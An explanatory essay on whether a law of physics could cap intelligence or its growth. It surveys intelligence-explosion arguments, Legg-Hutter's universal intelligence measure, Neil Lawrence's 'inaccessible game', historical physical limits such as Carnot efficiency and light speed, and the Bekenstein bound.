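# Could a law of physics limit intelligence?

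## What would it mean for a law of physics to limit intelligence?

A law of physics that limited intelligence would prevent any cell, brain or computer from exceeding a certain level of intelligence, or from improving faster than a certain rate. It would resemble the laws that prevent signals from travelling faster than light and prevent engines running in a cycle from turning all the heat they take in into work. Such a law is speculative, and physicists have not established one. They have established limits on operations that thinking systems perform. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat released by erasing information, and the Bekenstein bound gives the maximum information that a region of a given size and energy can contain. It is still unknown whether limits of this kind amount to a limit on intelligence itself.

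The question comes up most often in debates about an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could start a chain of ever more capable successors. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, David Chalmers (2010) accepted that the laws of physics would stop such a chain at some point, but doubted that this would happen anywhere near the human level.

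### Ceilings, growth limits and cost bounds

The claim that physics limits intelligence can mean at least three things. Physics might set a maximum level of intelligence that any system can reach, a maximum rate at which intelligence can increase, or a minimum amount of energy, time or matter that a given information-processing task requires.

A minimum on the resources needed for each gain in ability does not by itself set a maximum ability. If every further step takes at least a fixed number of joules, a system with twice the energy may be able to take twice as many steps, stopping only when the energy runs out. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so a mind that drew on the whole galaxy might surpass one that drew on the Sun, although expansion on that scale would be very slow.

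Ord's equations for AI systems that help to build their successors distinguish precisely between a ceiling and a growth limit. Let $A$ be a measure of capability and $\dot{A}$ its rate of change. If the rate is proportional to capability, $\dot{A} = kA$, capability grows exponentially. A ceiling at $K$ subtracts a term, giving $\dot{A} = kA - kA^2/K$, and the curve flattens as it nears $K$. With only a cap on the percentage growth rate, $\dot{A}/A$, capability can keep rising forever, but no faster than exponentially.

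Ord thinks a limit on growth is particularly likely to come from what he calls the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, which probably cannot shrink to zero. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, which adds up to infinitely many doublings within four years. Any minimum generation time rules out this result, however large the gain from each round. Growth can still be very steep, and the minimum does not cap the level it can reach.

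People easily confuse these claims. In the mailing-list exchange *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?* (Resch, 2023), Kelly Anderson asked whether intellectual progress might meet growing resistance, as a body does when it approaches the speed of light. Jason Resch answered yes and inferred a ceiling on intelligence from physical limits on computing speed and memory density. His reply doesn't answer Anderson's question, which was about a limit on growth.

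A law also differs from an engineering obstacle. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips takes decades, by Ord's estimate, and designing a better training run takes months. Those delays could set the pace of progress for a long time, but they come from particular technologies. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* also distinguishes the difficulty of obtaining chips from limits in mathematics and physics, and asks whether self-improvement resembles a perpetual-motion machine.

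Other limits hold for only one substrate, the physical material a mind or computer is made of, such as neurons or silicon. Chalmers expects a brain that keeps its biological core to face limits on speed, and perhaps on architecture, that other systems may not share. Similarly, Ord says that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same hardware. A law of physics that limits intelligence would have to hold for all these systems, so it would have to be stated in quantities they all have, such as energy, time, temperature and information.

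### Bits, entropy and thermal energy

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One toss of a fair coin gives one bit, and three tosses, which have eight equally likely outcomes, give three bits.

Entropy measures how many states a system might be in, with likely states counting for more than unlikely ones. For states with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result. Physicists use the same quantity for the molecules of a gas, and usually give it in joules per kelvin. One bit is about $10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin.

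Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and a forecast of either is right nine times in ten. The forecast reduces your uncertainty from one bit to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the forecast and the weather is about 0.53 bits.

Heat keeps every particle jostling with a typical energy of $kT$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, $kT$ is about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A photon of green light carries roughly 90 times as much energy.

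### Why some ceiling is almost trivial

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. He compared the question to asking whether strength has one, then argued, using hardly any physics, that for a fixed amount of computation "there is some smartest one".

If a computation is limited to a budget of, for example, $10^{40}$ operations, and each operation comes from a finite set, then only finitely many different computations fit within the budget. For any measure of intelligence that gives each of them a score, at least one computation has the highest score, and no computation within the budget can do better on that measure. Because this argument works for every measure, we learn very little from it about any particular one.

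A related formal result comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who constructed an agent, AIXItl, that outperforms every other agent with a program of at most $l$ bits and a computing time of at most $t$. AIXItl needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of only 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$, so AIXItl needs far more computing time than the agents it outperforms.

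Christiano answered that intelligence probably has no bound without a fixed budget. A best behaviour still exists for a given goal and a given place in the world, but working it out would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the agent might be in, which no physical system could finish.

The argument for a ceiling on intelligence needs only one premise from physics, that a region of finite size and energy can hold finitely many bits and carry out finitely many operations in a given time. If this is true, there is a best program for the region, and a ceiling follows almost immediately. The more interesting disputes are whether anyone can put a value on the ceiling, whether it is the same in every substrate, and whether it is near human level.

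Games show that knowing a ceiling on performance exists tells us little about how far away it is. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that perfect play exists in tic-tac-toe and that a program easily learns it. Perfect play exists in chess too, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game would take far too much computation. Hutter guesses that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player.

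The fixed-budget argument gives a separate ceiling for each budget of operations. Two substrates with the same energy and volume may perform different numbers of operations, so their ceilings may differ. A universal ceiling would be the highest one for any physically possible substrate, and nobody knows which substrate would set it.

### How the choice of measure decides the answer

All of this supposes some measure of intelligence, and the choice of measure can make a limiting law trivial, substantial or false. The best-known formal proposal comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

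$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Chess against a particular opponent is one example, and guessing the number of heads in two coin tosses is another.
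- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on some fixed reference computer.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves the weight of an environment for each extra bit in its description, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would therefore score very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

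The score $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) always lies between 0 and 1. No environment pays more than 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1 either. An ideal agent called AIXI reaches the highest possible value. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment, but computable agents can come closer and closer to it. Here, then, is a ceiling on intelligence that owes nothing to energy, heat or the speed of light. It follows from the way Legg and Hutter set up the sum, and it would stand if the constants of nature were different. (The choice of reference computer is a further weakness, since changing it can change which of two agents scores higher.)

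Even this ceiling can disappear when the scale changes. Hutter considers a chess program whose score $I$ rises steadily towards a maximum of 1, and then replaces $I$ with $1/(1-I)$. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score now grows without limit as play approaches perfection. The programs and their ranking do not change. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that a tiny advantage in score might be decisive in a close contest.

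Limits on growth depend even more on the choice of scale. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of a measure of playing strength, as Ord explains, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A law that allowed linear growth but ruled out exponential growth would be true or false depending on whether one measured progress in Elo or in odds. But the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound.

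If intelligence is measured per joule, a minimum energy requirement for each unit of capability limits it directly. When each unit requires at least $c$ joules, no system can get more than $1/c$ units per joule. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose view Ord discusses, also treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency. He argues that it is the ability to learn a wide range of skills efficiently, which makes it capability per unit of input, such as data or computation. Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition. They say that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Physics has its best chance of yielding a genuine law if intelligence is measured by efficiency, though such a law would leave open how much a system with plenty of energy could do.

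Measures of tasks achieved can mislead in the opposite direction. The evaluation group METR reports a "time horizon" for AI systems, based on how long a person would take to do the tasks the systems can complete. Ord observes that this number could in principle go to infinity, and that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Other systems might still solve much harder problems or learn from far fewer examples. Conversely, some tasks, such as winning a game that is lost from the start, have a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise.

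### How far away might a limit be?

Chalmers treats a limit on intelligence as one of several "structural obstacles" to an intelligence explosion. He grants that the laws of physics and the principles of computation may well impose limits, but he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to them, and it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived near an upper bound. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, which compounds to about 21 percent. Such a process stalls even though no law sets a ceiling there, since higher levels exist and a different route might reach them.

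The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is less confident that any limit lies far above human intelligence. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but argues against runaway growth. His "limits of intelligence" argument starts with physical limits such as the speed of light, which he allows probably restrict electronic machines much less than biology restricts brains. He then adds limits that emerge from complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, an observed correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have similar limits. Walsh writes that nothing shows humans are near such a limit, but that there is equally little reason to assume it is far above us.

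Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh point by point. He agrees that limits exist, and had already listed many of them, but argues that they may be too remote to make any practical difference. Walsh illustrates diminishing returns by supposing that each improvement is half the size of the last, so the total never more than doubles. Yampolskiy responds with the series $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, whose terms also shrink but whose sum grows without bound. However, the sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, so unbounded growth of this type could look very much like a standstill. Yampolskiy also suggests that the constants of physics may change over time, but there is no accepted evidence that they do.

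Neither author supplies a number, so their disagreement is mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Dunbar's number is a weak guide because it is a regularity among primates that nobody has derived from anything more general. Chalmers's point about coincidence seems stronger. If a universal ceiling could lie anywhere over many orders of magnitude, it would be odd for humans to be just beneath it. The point has much less force against a limit that holds only for neurons, because natural selection could have pushed brains close to such a limit. In a later discussion, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers placed all the human minds that have ever lived in the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds, but this states his view without adding evidence for it.

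Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top of the $\Upsilon$ scale but does not rule it out. Nobody has measured where humans fall on it. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human, with a brain so specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

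## What evidence would such a law need?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued for a physical limit on intelligence in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, which compares superintelligence with perpetual motion. He asks readers to imagine that in 1925 every major carmaker was racing to build a car that needed no fuel. They would all have failed, because thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. Lawrence appeals in particular to the second law, which states that the entropy of an isolated system never falls.

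Lawrence suspects that the people now putting billions into superintelligence are chasing a similar impossibility, and calls its promise "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion". In a footnote, he narrows his criticism to a "superintelligence singularity", in which machines go on improving themselves without limit. He does expect AI to change the world as much as the car did.

Lawrence gave a fuller version of his argument in a March 2026 talk called *Information, Energy and Intelligence*. He argues that any intelligent system has to acquire information, store it, process it, erase some of it to make room for more, and act. Memory takes up space, and erasure releases heat. The Cramér-Rao bound, a result in statistics, limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from a given amount of data. A machine that improves itself faces these constraints in every round, so Lawrence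 concludes that it cannot improve forever.

These bounds set the minimum resources needed for a given result, so they need not imply a ceiling on intelligence. For example, when someone estimates how often a roughly fair coin lands heads, the Cramér-Rao bound puts the typical error at no less than 5 percentage points with 100 tosses and half a point with 10,000. More data always allows a better estimate. Similarly, thermodynamics ruled out a car that runs without fuel, but it did not stop cars from becoming several times faster than they were in 1925. Lawrence's comparison counts only against the claim that limited resources could produce unlimited intelligence.

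Lawrence uses Landauer's principle to estimate the minimum energy a brain needs to erase information. He assumes $10^{15}$ operations a second, each erasing one bit at room temperature, and gets about 100 joules a year. A human brain uses about $6 \times 10^8$ joules a year, millions of times more. If these figures are roughly right, something other than Landauer's principle limits brains.

### The inaccessible game

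Lawrence has tried to put the comparison on a firmer footing with a mathematical model that he calls the inaccessible game. It has no players. Like Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells changes according to fixed rules, it simply runs. The first paper on it, Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, starts from three axioms that the mathematicians John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster published in 2011. They describe how much information a process loses:

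- When a process has two stages, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each stage.
- When a coin with probability $\lambda$ of landing heads decides which of two processes to run, the loss is $\lambda$ times the loss from one plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the loss from the other.
- A small change in the process makes only a small change in the loss.

Baez, Fritz and Leinster proved that the only way to satisfy all three conditions is to define the loss as the entropy before the process minus the entropy after it, multiplied by a constant. If you roll an eight-sided die and record only whether the result is odd or even, you start with 3 bits and keep 1, so you lose 2.

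Lawrence adds a fourth axiom, information isolation, under which no outside observer can take information out of the game or put any in. The game consists of variables, and each variable taken by itself has an entropy $h_i$, its marginal entropy. Lawrence argues that isolation keeps the sum of the marginal entropies constant, provided that all variables count alike and that the total grows in proportion to their number:

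$$\sum_i h_i = C$$

The entropy of the whole system, $H$, can be smaller than this sum, because variables may be correlated, so that knowing one tells you something about another. The shortfall is the multi-information, $I = \sum_i h_i - H$. With only two variables, it is the same as their mutual information. Putting the definition into the conservation rule gives

$$I + H = C$$

This is the same rule in another form. Suppose two fair coins always land the same way up. Each coin has a marginal entropy of 1 bit, and the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, so $I = 1$ and $H = 1$. If the coins become independent, the pair has 2 bits of entropy, so $I = 0$ and $H = 2$. The sum $I + H$ stays at 2 bits, and someone who looked at only one coin would notice no change.

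To make the game change over time, Lawrence adds a rule that $H$ rises as fast as the constraint allows. Correlation therefore falls as entropy grows. He compares this to a ball rolling downhill, with correlation as the potential energy and entropy as the kinetic energy.

### What Lawrence assumes and what he derives

Lawrence presents information isolation and the fastest possible rise in entropy as postulates, not results. He also restricts the game to exponential families, a large class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve, and says he has not shown that the axioms require this restriction.

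He derives the game's equations of motion from these assumptions. The equations have a reversible part, like the swing of a frictionless pendulum, and an irreversible part, like friction. This split resembles the one in GENERIC, a framework physicists use for systems away from equilibrium. The match is incomplete because, for a mass on a spring, one of GENERIC's mathematical conditions held only in a special symmetric case.

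Lawrence then argues that in a very large system, keeping the marginal entropies constant can amount to keeping energy constant. This holds only if correlations do not extend across the whole system, so it can fail near a phase transition. He checked the scaling behind this argument numerically in the Curie-Weiss model, a simplified magnet in which every atom interacts with every other.

He uses the link to energy to derive Landauer's principle in a new way. Resetting a random bit to 0 lowers its marginal entropy by one bit, so the marginal entropies of other variables must rise by one bit in total. A reversible operation would only move the information elsewhere, where someone could in principle recover it. Erasing it permanently requires raising the system's total entropy, which near thermal equilibrium releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat.

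Two later papers revise the foundations. Lawrence (2026), in *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game*, points out that the natural starting state has $H = 0$ and all of $C$ in correlation. Ordinary entropy does not allow this, because a pair of coins is at least as uncertain as either coin alone. He therefore switches to the quantum version, von Neumann entropy, under which two entangled particles can have zero entropy as a pair even when each has maximum entropy by itself. Lawrence (2026), in *The No Barber Principle*, gives a separate reason for the switch, based on the requirement that the game never need an outside referee. He describes these arguments as "informal, but suggestive".

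None of the three papers defines a quantity for intelligence. The only numerical bound on information processing they contain is Landauer's, from 1961.

Lawrence's slides for the March talk come closer. They treat intelligence as a form of energy efficiency and include the known limit that a device measuring its surroundings can extract at most $kT \ln 2$ of extra work for each bit of mutual information. At room temperature, a device would need about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits, or some 40 exabytes, to gain one joule this way. In a blog post, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Lawrence notes that such limits matter in biochemistry but give little intuition about larger systems.

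Lawrence is open about how tentative the work is. In the November post he expected to have made "some clumsy mathematical errors". In the March talk he said he was not claiming that reality must obey the game's rules, although he also presented the game as a reason to think unbounded superintelligence is impossible. A June talk, *The Inaccessible Game*, still listed limits on intelligence among its conclusions. The conclusions of *Information and Intelligence*, in October, no longer mentioned them, and Lawrence told his audience that if the conservation of marginal entropy is flawed, "everything else I've done collapses".

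The game also exchanges no information with its surroundings, whereas an intelligent system, by Lawrence's own account, takes in information and acts. One could treat an agent and its whole environment as one isolated game, but $C$ would then describe the two together and would not limit the agent. The agent's knowledge of its environment is a correlation between the two, which counts towards $I$, and $I$ can change.

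Lawrence also uses conservation to argue that a self-improving AI cannot create information from nothing. But a system can improve by working out the consequences of information it already has. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

### How two accepted limits earned their standing

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest to something cold. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no heat engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. A reversible engine can also run backwards, using work to pump heat from the cold side to the hot side.

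Suppose a reversible engine turns 100 joules of heat into 40 joules of work, and an inventor claims to get 50 joules from the same 100. Use 40 of those 50 joules to run the reversible engine backwards. It returns 100 joules to the hot side, which is now as it was at the start, and 10 joules of work are left over. The two engines together have drawn those 10 joules from the cold side and turned them entirely into work. A ship with such a machine could cross the ocean by cooling the sea. If this is impossible, so is the inventor's engine, whatever its design. The highest possible efficiency, $\eta$, depends only on the two temperatures, measured from absolute zero:

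$$\eta \leq 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

A heat engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin has a maximum efficiency of 40 percent. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that engines neither create nor destroy. In the early 1850s, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt his argument without this mistake and reached the same conclusion.

Engineers have since tried very different machines, with a strong commercial incentive to beat Carnot's formula. Steam engines, diesel engines and gas turbines all stay within its limit, as do thermoelectric generators, which have no moving parts. The best gas-fired power stations now turn about 64 percent of their heat into work, while the formula allows about 84 percent for gas that enters the turbine at 1,600°C. Fuel cells can sometimes exceed the efficiency that the formula would allow an engine burning the same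 fuel, but they turn chemical energy directly into electricity and are not heat engines. Excluding them does not look like an excuse, because the formula clearly applies only to heat engines.

The speed of light has a similar history, except that the theory came well before the most direct tests. In 1905 Albert Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at steady velocities, and that they all measure the same speed of light, $c$. It follows that bringing a mass $m$ to a speed $v$ takes an energy of

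$$mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)$$

which grows without limit as $v$ approaches $c$. William Bertozzi tested this in 1964 by timing electrons over a distance of 8.4 metres. According to Newton's mechanics, his most energetic electrons should have travelled at nearly eight times the speed of light. Bertozzi found that their speed levelled off at about $c$. For some of the beams he also measured the heat that the electrons left in a target, which confirmed that they carried the extra energy even though they had hardly gained any speed.

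An exact limit also makes an apparent violation easy to recognise. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have after a journey of 730 kilometres. Other physicists immediately understood that the result, if correct, would break the limit set by the speed of light. Within months the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable.

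### What a law of intelligence would have to offer

Work, temperature and speed mean the same thing in every machine. A law of intelligence would also need a quantity that researchers can measure the same way in cells, brains and computers. IQ tests don't provide one, because they compare people with other people. Legg and Hutter's $\Upsilon$ applies to any agent, but nobody can compute it exactly. The investor Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that intelligence has no technical definition, and he prefers to reason about how hard problems are to compute. If he means that nobody can supply a definition, he is too pessimistic, since Fagan's physical theory of intelligence attempts one. But Lawrence has not yet supplied a definition that would let anyone compare two systems.

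The law would also need to set a numerical limit. The claim that intelligence must dissipate energy is probably true, but it would still be true if the minimum were a trillionth of what any real system dissipates. By Carnot's formula, a heat engine operating between 500 and 300 kelvin can't be more than 40 percent efficient. The inaccessible game gives no equivalent figure for a mind.

Support for the inequality could come from a derivation that starts from physics people already accept, or from repeated failures to violate it, as long as the attempts used very different designs and the designers were really trying. The physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that no physical process can compute what a Turing machine cannot, rests largely on such failures. Lawrence offers a derivation, but it starts from new postulates and arrives at Landauer's principle, which physicists already had. That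 result is encouraging for the game, but it adds nothing to the case for a limit on intelligence, because the principle was just as well established before.

Finally, the law should make a prediction that its rivals do not. Bertozzi's experiment was persuasive because Newton's and Einstein's predictions differed by a factor of nearly eight. Lawrence predicts that no machine will improve itself without limit. People who think self-improvement will be slowed by the time it takes to build chips, or by good ideas becoming harder to find, predict the same thing over any period we are likely to observe, so a slowdown would fit all of these views.

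Lawrence's proposal therefore meets none of these requirements yet, and is more accurately called a research programme than a candidate law. Its most useful contribution so far may be the question of what the second law's equivalent for intelligence would be.

### Why plateaus, animals and the silent sky prove little

An observation supports a law only to the extent that it would be surprising if the law were false. In Bayesian terms, it multiplies the odds on the law by

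$$\frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{law})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{no law})}$$

If a law would make an observation certain, but the observation had an 80 percent chance without the law, seeing it raises the odds that the law exists by a factor of only 1.25. Several popular arguments for a limit on intelligence rely on weak evidence of this kind.

One argument for such a law is based on technologies that stop improving. A Messerschmitt with a piston engine set a speed record of 755 kilometres an hour in 1939, and no piston-engined aircraft officially beat it until 1969, by which time jets had flown more than four times as fast. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so someone who studied only propeller aircraft could have mistaken a limit on propellers for a limit on how fast any aircraft could fly. A plateau in one type of AI would be just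 as ambiguous, particularly if it appeared on a test with a maximum score.

The fact that no animal is cleverer than humans is weak evidence for such a law, because the first species on a planet to wonder about limits on intelligence will usually be the cleverest one there, whether or not a limit exists. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last three million years, so evolution has also had little time to go further. The human brain takes about a fifth of the energy we use at rest, so natural selection may have stopped where the benefit of extra intelligence no longer made up for the extra energy. The evidence would be stronger if several unrelated lineages had reached the same level of intelligence and then stayed there for tens of millions of years despite strong selection for more.

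The most ambitious argument of this kind starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological civilisation would need 1 to 100 million years to spread across the galaxy, whose thin disc is about 10 billion years old. The argument is that if intelligence could grow far beyond the human level, some civilisation should have filled the galaxy by now, so perhaps a limit on intelligence prevents them all from doing so.

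The argument needs the silence to be surprising, and it may not be. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) found in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that, given the scientific uncertainty, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. An average estimate of the number of civilisations can hide this possibility. Suppose the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in $10^{30}$. The average of the two implies a galaxy full of life, yet there is still an even chance that we are alone in it. If silence had a 50 percent chance without any ceiling on intelligence, observing it could at most double the odds that a ceiling exists.

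To explain why we see no alien civilisations, a ceiling would also have to be low enough to stop them from spreading between stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note that an explanation must apply to almost every civilisation, because even if 99 percent destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 percent could still be visible. A law of physics would meet that requirement, since it would apply to all of them. But a ceiling far above human intelligence would not prevent interstellar travel, because humans have already sent probes into interstellar space and a civilisation with 100 million years could travel slowly.

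The silent sky has other possible explanations too. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes that civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth. If so, they might stay small or collapse, however intelligent their members were. We cannot tell from the silence which explanation is right, so it is very weak evidence for a limit on intelligence.

### A test that could go either way

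Suppose a physicist derived a law under which learning one bit about an unfamiliar environment always releases at least $100\,kT \ln 2$ of heat, or about $3 \times 10^{-19}$ joules at room temperature. Accepted physics gives no reason to expect this figure.

Experimenters could test the law by tossing coins to choose a hidden rule that governs something the learner can sense. For a single cell, one toss could decide which of two chemicals signals food. For a person or a computer, 20 tosses could choose among about a million possible patterns in a sequence of lights. The experimenters would then measure how many bits were learned by calculating the mutual information between the rule and the learner's later behaviour, and divide the heat released by that number.

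A learner that already knew the answer could seem to learn it without using energy. Coin tosses prevent this because nobody can know the results in advance, so any information the learner has about them must have arrived during the experiment. The experimenters would also have to count the heat released in clearing the learner's memory for each new trial.

The result would favour the law if cells, silicon chips and superconducting circuits all improved until they came close to $100\,kT \ln 2$ per bit and then stopped, despite further attempts to improve them. The minimum should also be proportional to temperature, so a circuit at 30 kelvin should be able to learn with a tenth of the heat it would need at 300 kelvin, not counting the heat from its refrigerator. Ordinary engineering obstacles would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because there is no reason for current leaking through silicon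 and ions leaking through a cell membrane to lead to the same minimum.

A single device that learned at $60\,kT \ln 2$ per bit would refute the law, once other laboratories had repeated the result and ruled out hidden knowledge and uncounted heat. The law's supporters would need a new derivation to lower the figure to 50, because if they could lower it after every such result, no experiment could refute the law.

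The experiment might also be inconclusive. If every learner released a million times more heat than the supposed minimum, the results would fit whether or not the law was true. Even a law that passed the test would only set a minimum amount of heat for each bit learned. A system running on the brain's 20 watts at body temperature could learn up to about $2 \times 10^{27}$ bits a year without breaking it. To derive a limit on intelligence from the law, one would also have to show that the energy available to a mind is limited, and that no amount of thinking could make up for bits it had not learned.

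## How much information can a piece of matter hold, and how fast can it compute?

Physicists have derived numerical limits on two things that thinking requires, memory and speed. The Bekenstein bound limits memory, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how quickly a system of given energy can pass from one state to a fully distinguishable one. Both limits depend only on size, energy and the constants of nature, so they apply whatever the system is made of.

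### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system of total energy $E$ that fits inside a sphere of radius $R$ can contain at most

$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. Here $c$ is the speed of light and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant $h$ divided by $2\pi$, about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. The energy includes the energy of the system's mass, $mc^2$.

A human brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and roughly fits inside a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres. Its mass is equivalent to $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ joules, so the bound is about $2.7 \times 10^{42}$ bits. A brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and at a few bits each they would store something like $10^{15}$ bits. The bound is about $10^{27}$ times larger. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of Landauer's principle) estimated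 from how fast people learn and forget that they retain only about a billion bits.

Bekenstein reached the bound by thinking about black holes. Anyone could reduce the entropy of the universe by throwing hot gas into a black hole, unless the hole itself had entropy. Bekenstein argued in the early 1970s that it does, in proportion to the area $A$ of its horizon, the surface from within which nothing can escape. Stephen Hawking's work soon settled the amount:

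$$S = \frac{k c^3 A}{4 G \hbar}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant.

In a thought experiment, someone lowers a box of radius $R$ and energy $E$ on a rope towards a large black hole and lets go when the box touches the horizon. The box does work on the way down, so it adds less energy to the hole, and enlarges the horizon less, than if it simply fell. But the centre of the box cannot get closer to the horizon than $R$, so general relativity requires the horizon's area to grow by at least $8\pi G R E/c^4$. By the formula above, this adds $2\pi k R E/(\hbar c)$ to the hole's entropy. The box's own entropy is lost into the hole, so total entropy would fall, violating the second law, if the box had held more entropy than the hole gained. The gain is therefore an upper limit on the box's entropy, and dividing it by $k \ln 2$ gives the limit in bits.

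William Unruh and Robert Wald objected to this argument in 1982, saying that radiation near the horizon would push back on the box, so the second law could hold without any limit on the box's entropy. Another difficulty, called the "species problem", was that if nature had enough types of particle, a box holding a single particle of unknown type could have arbitrarily high entropy without any extra energy.

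The bound grows with energy, but a sphere of fixed size can hold only so much energy before it becomes a black hole. Its capacity then depends on its surface area, at roughly $10^{69}$ bits per square metre. A black hole with a radius of 7 centimetres could hold nearly $10^{68}$ bits, but it would have about eight times the mass of the Earth.

### From thought experiment to proof

The gravitational constant cancels out of Bekenstein's formula, which suggests that gravity is not essential to it. A proof without gravity took a long time because $S$, $E$ and $R$ are hard to define together. In quantum field theory, even empty space fluctuates, and the fluctuations just inside a boundary are correlated with those just outside, so any region taken by itself has infinite entropy. One could instead use the entropy and average energy of the whole quantum state, but *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018),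 a short review, notes that those definitions allow violations of the bound.

Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, solved the problem by measuring everything against the vacuum. Let $\rho$ be the state of the fields in a region that contains some object, and $\rho_0$ their state when the region is empty. Both have infinite entropy, but the infinities come from the boundary and cancel when one subtracts one entropy from the other. For the energy side, Casini wrote the vacuum state as $\rho_0 = e^{-K}/\mathrm{tr}\,e^{-K}$, which defines a quantity $K$. In the simplest case, where the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, $K$ is the energy multiplied by $2\pi$ times its distance from the boundary, in units where $\hbar$ and $c$ equal 1. An object at distance $R$ has $K \approx 2\pi R E$, which is Bekenstein's expression. The bound becomes

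$$S(\rho) - S(\rho_0) \leq \langle K \rangle_\rho - \langle K \rangle_{\rho_0}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages. Rearranged, this inequality is the same as the requirement that the relative entropy of $\rho$ and $\rho_0$ cannot be negative. Relative entropy measures how easily an observer could tell two states apart, and it is never negative for any pair of states, so the bound follows at once.

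This also removes the species problem. Extra types of particle add entropy to the object, but they also add entropy to the vacuum's fluctuations, which makes the object harder to distinguish from the vacuum. Casini showed that the difference between the two entropies levels off as the number of types grows.

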